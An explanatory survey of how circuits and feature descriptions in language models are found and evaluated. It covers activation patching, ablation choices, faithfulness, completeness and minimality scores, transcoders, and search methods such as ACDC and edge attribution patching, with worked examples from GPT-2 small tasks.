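# Testing the robustness and quality of circuit and feature explanations in language models

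## Circuits, features and what can change an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. For language models, the explanation is usually a circuit or a feature description. A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. A feature description is a phrase or sentence about what one internal unit responds to. Another language model now usually writes the description.

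Circuit and feature explanations both depend on the analyst's choice of prompts, search method and settings, and the model used to write descriptions. Changing any of these may produce a different circuit for the same network, or a different description of the same unit. Researchers who study robustness measure how often that happens and try to work out when it matters.

### The model as a graph

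Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

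Layers in a transformer add to the vector they receive; they do not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Components read from it, which means that they apply a linear map to whatever it holds, and write to it, which means that they add their output back in. What one component has written stays there for all later ones unless something cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put this as an equation. Leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the stream after layer n is

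hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and every other term is what that block wrote. The heads within one attention block also contribute separately, so each Attn term is itself a sum over heads.

The input to an attention head in the eighth layer is a sum of separate contributions, one from each component in the earlier layers, and an analyst can alter one contribution without changing the others. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the second reads what the first wrote. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case. The model has only 12 layers with 12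 heads each, but it has many edges because every head has three inputs (the query and key, which determine which tokens it draws on, and the value, which determines what it copies from them), and each input receives the output of every component in the earlier layers.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, together with the claim that its nodes and edges produce the behaviour.

### Tracing a behaviour by patching

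To find those nodes and edges, a researcher needs a behaviour narrow enough to measure. The best-studied one is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced through GPT-2 small. For example, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should be followed by "Mary", since John is the one giving. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive difference means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

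Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary to isolate the choice between the two names, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average.

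The main tool for tracing the behaviour is activation patching. An activation is any value that the model computes on the way to its answer, and patching means overwriting one such value with its counterpart from a different run. This takes a second prompt, with the same form as the first but without the decisive information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in it, so there is no single right answer. The original is the clean prompt and this one the corrupted prompt. Then come three runs:

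1. In the clean run the model processes the clean prompt, and the analyst stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the analyst records the logits.
3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the stored clean value replaces the output of one component.

If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rises again in the third, patched run, the patched component carries some of the information that the corruption removed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalize this effect by dividing the increase in logit difference from the corrupted run to the patched run by the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the full preference. If the logit difference is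 3.6 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 0.9 in the patched run, the component scores 0.25. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows which heads affect the logit difference.

The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether restoring a component is enough to recover the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Suppose that component C needs input from both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, and the same holds for B, so denoising them one at a time misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If C instead needs only one of the two,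 denoising finds both and noising misses both. GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this second kind. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name to the output only after the researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

Finer methods patch a single edge, changing what one component receives from another without changing what other components receive. Wang and colleagues used a related technique, working backwards from the logits, to find a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. A few make the right answer less likely. To check such a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing the other activations with values meant to carry no relevant information. The circuit's faithfulness is how much of the original behaviour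 remains.

Two more tasks recur in this literature. In the greater-than task, studied in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. In the subject-verb agreement task, the prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", and the model should continue with a verb that agrees with the subject. The corrupted prompt replaces "keys" with "key".

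### Features and their descriptions

Heads and MLPs are large units, and an MLP in particular does many things at once. Studying its individual neurons is of limited help because they tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, in practice usually a direction, whose activation predicts a concept and plays a causal role in expressing it. A popular explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. They treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons can also respond to unrelated concepts when the model has room for every feature.

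The usual tool for extracting features is a sparse dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x, computes from it a much longer list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from the few that are left. A transcoder has the same build and a different target: given the input of an MLP layer, it has to reproduce the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two steps. With E and D for the encoder and decoder matrices and a and b for constant offsets, these are

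z = ReLU(E·x + a)

TC(x) = D·z + b

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature owns one row of E, which fixes when it activates, and one column of D, which fixes what it then adds to the output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor imitation and the second penalises feature activity. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse. For an SAE, x replaces MLP(x) in the first term, and the autoencoder's output replaces TC(x). The dictionaries can be very large, with 163,840 features per layer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

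Transcoders are useful for circuits because they replace the MLP between two features, so part of the link between an early feature and a late one follows from the weights alone. With one SAE before the MLP and another after it, the MLP's own neurons still sit between the features, and an analyst can work out the link only for the input at hand. With a transcoder, part of a feature's link to the vocabulary also follows from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues examined one feature in GPT-2 small whose weights tie it most strongly to tokens such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which come mostly from Polish surnames. Transcoder features also seem about as readable as SAE features. The researchers inspected 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

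A circuit can be much finer when its nodes are features. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of work. One defines a capability with a dataset of prompts and looks for the components behind it. The other follows features through the model on a single prompt, and its result is usually called an attribution graph.

Features come without labels, so most pipelines run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which a feature activates strongly, and give these to a second language model, the explainer, to describe what they have in common. The description may be as specific as "Polish surnames", but it is often vague. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) quote the example "variety of words on variety of topics" in *Circuit Insights*. They point out that the result depends on the explainer's prompt and fine-tuning and on the texts, and that the procedure uses one black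 box to explain another. A further model, the scorer, can then test how well the description predicts the feature's activations.

### Robustness, reliability and validity

An explanation is robust to the extent that it stays the same when someone changes a choice that should not matter, so calling an explanation robust means little without naming that choice. The choice may be part of the method or its settings, such as which algorithm scores the edges, whether it takes the mean or the median over prompts, or how many edges it keeps. It may also involve the data, as when a researcher draws another thousand sentences from the same generator or paraphrases the old ones. For a feature description, the choice may be the explainer that writes it.

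The meaning of "robustness" varies somewhat between papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses "variance" when the sample of prompts changes and reserves "robustness" for changes of method, but the broader sense of "robustness" covers both. Settings also differ, even on the standard tasks. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues (2024) score the model by a difference in probabilities, while Méloux and colleagues use a difference in logits.

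Robustness belongs under reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A method that returned the same 200 edges for every model would be perfectly reliable but worthless. Méloux and colleagues observe that the usual scores for a circuit, including faithfulness, apply only to that circuit and do not show whether a second search would find it again. Two searches may well return different circuits that both reproduce the behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude from such cases, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that a single discovered circuit is not enough to determine the mechanism. The evaluation scheme of Barez and colleagues accordingly has separate headings for stability (across seeds, settings and paraphrases) and causal validity. SAEs do badly on stability in *Rigorous Interpretation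 Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which fails them on reproducibility and rates them a "maybe" for falsifiability and for predictability.

The same worry arose earlier over saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's decision. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that imperceptible changes to an image can produce a very different map while the predicted label stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite fault in a popular method called guided backpropagation. Its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, so they were stable but depended very little on what the model had learned.

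Some changes of method alter the question, so they do not test robustness. Changing the random seed or the thousand sentences used in the search does not alter the question of how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects, so if the circuit shifts with them, the shift is noise. Méloux and colleagues treat each edge as having a true average effect over all prompts of the given kind, which any dataset can only estimate. A fresh sample leaves that true average unchanged. But the average is taken over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so a new way of corrupting the prompts changes the quantity being estimated.

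Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of corrupted prompt can change which components patching finds. Suppose the clean prompt begins with "John and Mary" and has John buy the flowers, so the right answer is the second name. If the corrupted prompt keeps that opening but has Mary buy the flowers, the right answer becomes the first name, and patching finds components that track which name it is as well as components that track its position. If the corrupted prompt also reverses the opening to "Mary and John", the right answer is again the second name, and patching no longer finds the components that track position. Two analysts who made these two choices would report different heads, and neither would be wrong. Published work differs in how it corrupts the prompt. The corrupted prompts that Miller and colleagues describe replace all three names, while Hanna and colleagues replace only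 the second "John", which leaves both candidate answers in the sentence.

It is not always clear whether a choice of method changes what is being tested or only how far the result can be trusted. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the indirect-object prompts in two ways, by replacing the second "John" with the other name and by adding random noise to that token's vector. Both remove the information about who is giving, but they flagged different heads. With probability as the measure, the name swap flagged three of the four heads that steer attention and neither of the two that detect the repeated name, while noise flagged two of the four and one of the two. Noise also made one of the detecting heads look harmful to the task, though earlier evidence indicated that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suggest, on what they describe as tentative evidence, that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text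 never produces. If they are right, both methods test the same thing and the noise results are less trustworthy.

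## Deciding what the circuit must reproduce

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the researcher ablates the rest of the model and measures the resulting output. Automatic searches select circuits that score well on such a test, so changing the test can change the circuit they return. The researcher therefore has to choose the test before the search. Choosing it afterwards would also let them pick whichever version gives their circuit the best score.

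### Six choices in every test

Miller and colleagues compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same test. The table lists the six choices that make up a test and shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they evaluated their indirect-object circuit.

| Choice | Options | Indirect-object evaluation (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse features | Heads |
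| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from a corrupted prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specific positions |
| Direction | Ablate parts of a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run | Ablate parts of a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

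Ablating an edge is more specific than ablating a node. Ablating a whole path isolates a single chain of components, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them often takes too much compute. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit in the form its discoverers used to describe it. If they list edges, the test should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, the test should respect them. Wang and colleagues instead described their circuit in terms of edges but ablated nodes.

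A circuit can be tested in four ways, depending on whether the researcher ablates activations in a clean run or restores clean ones in a corrupted run, and whether they do this inside or outside the circuit. In a clean run, ablating everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour intact, and ablating the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring clean values inside the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring them everywhere else should not. Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the first can be stricter. When the researcher restores the circuit's nodes in a corrupted run, their clean signal can still reach the output through edges that are not in the circuit. If every outside edge carries a corrupted value instead, the clean signal can only travel through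 the circuit.

### What each replacement value deletes

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that stays the same across prompts. Wang and colleagues avoided it because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. In their experience, zeroing also gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps information they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, so the average kept the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name. Every ordinary prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would also have kept the information that a name was repeated, and detecting that repetition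 is part of what the circuit is supposed to do.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a single corrupted prompt. This keeps whatever the original and corrupted prompts share and deletes the rest, but it also adds information specific to the corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues found a clear example in a task where the model names a famous player's sport from three possibilities. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling the whole model reduced accuracy to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always featured a player of a different sport and the model named that player's sport.

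The prompts used to compute a mean also affect the resulting circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than resampling did, probably because its means come from general training text. Such a mean keeps little task-specific information, so the circuit has to supply more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) is more cautious. It runs its main experiments with zero ablation, then repeats them with means over the corrupted prompts.

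### From logit differences to a score

For the indirect-object task, the usual score is the logit difference recovered:

recovered = 100% × (correct logit − incorrect logit, in the circuit) / (correct logit − incorrect logit, in the full model)

Wang and colleagues found that their circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. In 2024 Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, using resampled activations instead of means, and ablating at all token positions instead of only the specified ones. Ablating edges raised the score, while resampling and ablating at all positions lowered it. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, where the wrong name had the higher logit, to above 100%, where the circuit's logit difference exceeded the full model's. Edge ablation at the specified positions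 comes closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, and its median score was well over 100%.

Smaller details also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the sentence opened with the giver's name than with the receiver's.

The order of averaging matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. The alternative is to take the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose there are only two prompts:

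| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2 | |

The ratio of the means is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. The mean of the ratios is (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. The circuit looks somewhat too weak by the first calculation and too strong by the second, although it is far from the full model on both prompts. The mean of the ratios is also unstable, because the denominator is tiny when the full model barely separates the two names. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

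Another weakness of the formula is that it puts 0% at a logit difference of zero, which need not be what the model produces with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a version that subtracts this baseline:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answers to the clean and the corrupted prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose that m is 3 in the full network, −3 with everything resampled and 0 in the circuit. The older formula gives 0%, but f is 0.5, since the circuit has undone half of the effect of the ablation. The benchmark also fixes one corrupted prompt for each clean prompt, so that everyone who uses it runs the same test.

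Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, and the other is to find every component that affects it, including those that make the right answer less likely. They therefore replaced the single score with two, each covering circuits of many sizes:

circuit performance ratio = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

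circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit a method returns when it may keep a fraction k of the network's edges, where k runs from 0 to 1. In practice, f is measured at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. A circuit with an f of 1.2 improves the performance ratio (higher is better) but worsens the distance (0 is best).

### A known circuit that changes with the ablation

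Miller and colleagues tested whether all this is measurement error around one true circuit, using a model whose workings are known exactly. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

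The compiled model has two layers but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head. One edge runs directly from the input to that head. The program shows that the head uses only the token positions from this edge, and these are the same for every input of the same length.

Zero ablation deletes the positions the edge carries, which breaks the computation, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces them with identical positions from another prompt, which changes nothing, so the edge is left out. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth for grading three automatic search methods, and none fully recovered it. All three relied on resampling or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the resampling circuit, each recovered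 it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine an optimal circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. This is persuasive for X-Proportion, where both circuits are correct and the only question is whether working out positions is part of the task. The same question arises in language models. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the analyst wants to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that as given and wants to know how the model picks the name. Zhang and Nanda's results with noise suggest, though, that some ablations are still worse than others.

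An analyst can therefore claim that, on prompts of this kind, the circuit's edges preserve a given share of the logit difference when every other edge carries its value from the paired corrupted prompt. The claim does not extend to other ablations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports such a limit for its circuits, which it found by resampling. Under mean ablation, two circuits for a Python documentation task, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, fell to an accuracy of 0.00. A third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92.

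### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Scoring two circuits with the same test makes them comparable, but the better circuit may still score lower. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They started with published circuits for four language-model tasks and known circuits in ten small artificial models, then swapped some components for others to make many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. They then checked on 100 other prompts how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, in the greater-than task, a valid year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit that did better on this second check had the lower faithfulness.

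For pairs of edited greater-than circuits, the misranking rate was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. For comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and edited versions of it, the rate was 33.9% with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation. The problem also affected circuits from four automatic search methods. On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

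These rates make resampling look better than it is, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit gave the better answers. Many of the resampling errors were also small. On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked 2,879 pairs of edited circuits, of which 333 differed by five percentage points or more in their answers. Zero ablation's errors were more often large, with 10,607 of 16,234 misranked pairs differing by at least that much.

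Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replaced values. These change the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the changed inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the full model's values on some edges outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher score, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that the surrounding values can cause a misranking, but not that restoring a few arbitrary values would fix it.

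Newer software reports several measures together. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which runs six diagnostics because a single faithfulness score depends heavily on which ablation is used. More measures help only if they fail in different cases. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the worse circuit in 5,809 of Geng and colleagues' 151,605 comparisons of edited language-model circuits (about 4%).

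### Completeness

A faithful circuit can also leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but describes only half the mechanism. GPT-2 small comes close to this because it has backup heads. Disabling all its main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

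They therefore added a second criterion, completeness: the circuit should continue to match the model when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference and M is the full model. In the example, let C be one of the two subcircuits and let K be all of C. The circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the model still has the other subcircuit and succeeds, so the score is large.

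There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues chose some at random, removed whole classes of heads, and built other subsets one head at a time to maximize the score. Their circuit did well on the random subsets and the classes, but the head-by-head search found a subset with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the right answer less likely. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than their main circuit's, but removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

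Many later papers use a less compute-intensive test that removes the whole circuit from the model and checks whether the behaviour remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores this on the same scale as faithfulness. Ideally, the circuit alone scores 1 and the model without it scores 0, so a lower "completeness" score in this sense is better.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a circuit can omit edges the model uses and still pass one of two tests: being faithful to the model, or destroying the behaviour when removed. The paper describes three types of gate by which a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. Suppose the output adds B₁ and B₂, B₁ needs both A₁ and A₂, and B₂ needs either A₃ or A₄.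 The smallest fully faithful circuit can leave out A₃ or A₄. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must contain both A₃ and A₄, but it can leave out A₁ or A₂, since losing one of those already disables B₁.

Most searches work by noising, which tends to miss the inputs of OR gates. Chen and colleagues ran noising and denoising together and looked for edges that did well on both. They tried this with three search methods on the indirect-object, greater-than and agreement tasks in GPT-2 small, comparing circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing those found by noising alone, and the combined circuits varied less between random seeds. Faithfulness was about the same, so that score alone would not have shown an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their three gates don't cover exclusive-or, which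 responds when exactly one of two inputs is present.

Backup heads are hard to find because they do so little while the main heads are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablate each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, against 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. Adding the top-ranked heads to the circuit roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the analyst must already know the main heads to use this method.

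A simpler check is to delete the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something living, and in all four models the second search found almost nothing. The paper notes that this makes a compact backup circuit unlikely but does not rule out one spread over many edges.

### Minimality and comparison with chance

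The whole model is always faithful and complete, so Wang and colleagues needed a third criterion, minimality, to exclude heads that do nothing for the task. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K gives backup heads a chance to show an effect. Every head in their circuit passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Other papers use the word for something simpler. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, measure minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains, which says nothing about whether each edge is necessary.

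Whether a 1% effect is meaningful depends on how large an effect an irrelevant component would have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, estimated this by adding a random path to a circuit, removing one of the new edges and recording how much the score changed. They repeated this up to 10,000 times. In a minimal circuit, every edge should matter more than at least 90% of these random ones. They reject minimality if any edge falls significantly short of that standard, after correcting for the number of edges tested. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits both failed, and they could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness. Their results for a documentation-completion circuit are inconsistent, because the main text counts it as minimal but an appendix reports that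 fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.

They put two more strict tests to the same six circuits, of which two came from compiled Tracr models and four from trained transformers:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. None of the four trained circuits passed. The indirect-object circuit came closest, beating the full model on 24% of prompts.
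- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Among the trained circuits, only one for continuing repeated sequences passed.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests, as they should. The equivalence test is very strict because it counts only whether the circuit or the model did better, not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails. The independence test may be too lenient, because a circuit passes when the test detects no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses one.

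The published circuits did better in comparison with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. With resampling, ablating either circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. The removal test that later papers use for completeness therefore depends on the replacement value, just as faithfulness does.

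A comparison with chance can also show that a plausible circuit explains very little. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria of Wang and colleagues to how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The heads named in the analysis did no better on their own than a random set of the same size, or than no heads at all. With twelve more heads, for a total of 79, the circuit kept about 60% of the full model's margin. With 189 heads it did better than the full model, because the late heads outside the circuit on balance suppress the right answer. That excess would count against the circuit on Mueller and colleagues' circuit-model distance.

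## Finding a circuit at an affordable cost

Once the analyst has chosen a test, the most direct way to find a circuit is to patch each edge in turn and keep the edges that change the score most. This requires a separate forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for each edge on every prompt. Two models in Pythia, a family of open language models, have graphs with 80,581 edges each. With 100 prompts, scoring every edge in one of these graphs exactly takes about 8 million forward passes, or about 16 million if the analyst recomputes the corrupted activation for every edge instead of storing it.

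Some automatic methods need roughly one pass per edge. Others estimate the effects of all edges from gradients, or train a mask that switches edges on and off.

### Pruning one edge at a time

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with the whole graph and removes whatever it can:

1. Take all the edges as the current circuit C, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
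2. For each edge e into the current component, run the model with corrupted values on e and on every edge already removed.
3. Measure by KL divergence how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. Remove e permanently if this divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ:

KL(full model ‖ C without e) − KL(full model ‖ C) < τ

The edges that remain are the circuit. In GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for the greater-than task, and these included all five component types in the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

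ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still ablated, so it partly accounts for how edges work together. If two edges can substitute for each other, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because doing so has little effect, and keeps the other, which has become necessary. ACDC can also miss components that make the right answer less likely.

The threshold has no natural value, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values for each of five Pythia models. For Pythia-410M, three neighbouring thresholds gave circuits of 5,949, 3,444 and 2,073 edges. A single search took between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours. In total, they used about 289 GPU-hours to choose thresholds and 447 GPU-hours to find 75 circuits.

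### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the patched runs with an estimate. Suppose an edge runs from component u to component v. Let a be u's output on the clean prompt, a′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and x the input that v reads on the clean prompt. Since x is a sum of contributions from earlier components, patching the edge changes it by exactly a′ − a. If m is the score, such as the logit difference, the exact effect of the patch is

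effect = m(x + a′ − a) − m(x)

For a small change, a smooth function is close to its tangent. The first-order approximation is therefore

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂x

where ∂m/∂x is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each number in v's input. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

This is edge attribution patching (EAP). It requires one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass from the score to get the gradient at every component's input. Each edge then requires only a dot product. For 100 prompts, the total is 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes, however many edges the graph has. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the same per-prompt count.

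EAP's estimates can be rough, and on a task of completing Python documentation they explained only about 27% of the variance in the exact effects. Yet Syed and colleagues found that EAP identified the edges of known circuits better than ACDC did, which surprised them because EAP approximates the operation that ACDC carries out exactly. A likely reason is that the search needs only a good ranking of edges, so errors in the size of an effect matter less than errors in the ranking. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to shrink the graph and then running ACDC on what remains.

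### Where the gradient misleads

The tangent approximates the effect of patching poorly when the score has levelled off. Suppose that m rises from 0 to 1 as a component's input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The input is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as zero. Attention heads can saturate like this when nearly all of their attention is already on one token.

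EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, averages the gradient over Z points on the way from the corrupted value to the clean one:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (average of ∂m/∂x over the Z points)

With five evenly spaced points in the example, the inputs are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With ten points the estimate is −0.9, and it approaches −1 as Z grows.

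Mueller and colleagues distinguish two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs mixes only the clean and corrupted token vectors at the start of the model, and the network computes the later activations from the mixture. The number of steps grows with Z. EAP-IG-activations mixes the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so the number of steps grows with Z times the number of layers. With five points and 24 layers, that is about 120 steps per prompt instead of five. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced the inputs version, found that it recovered the greater-than circuit with better precision and recall than EAP. On the indirect-object circuit, the two methods recovered edges about equally well.

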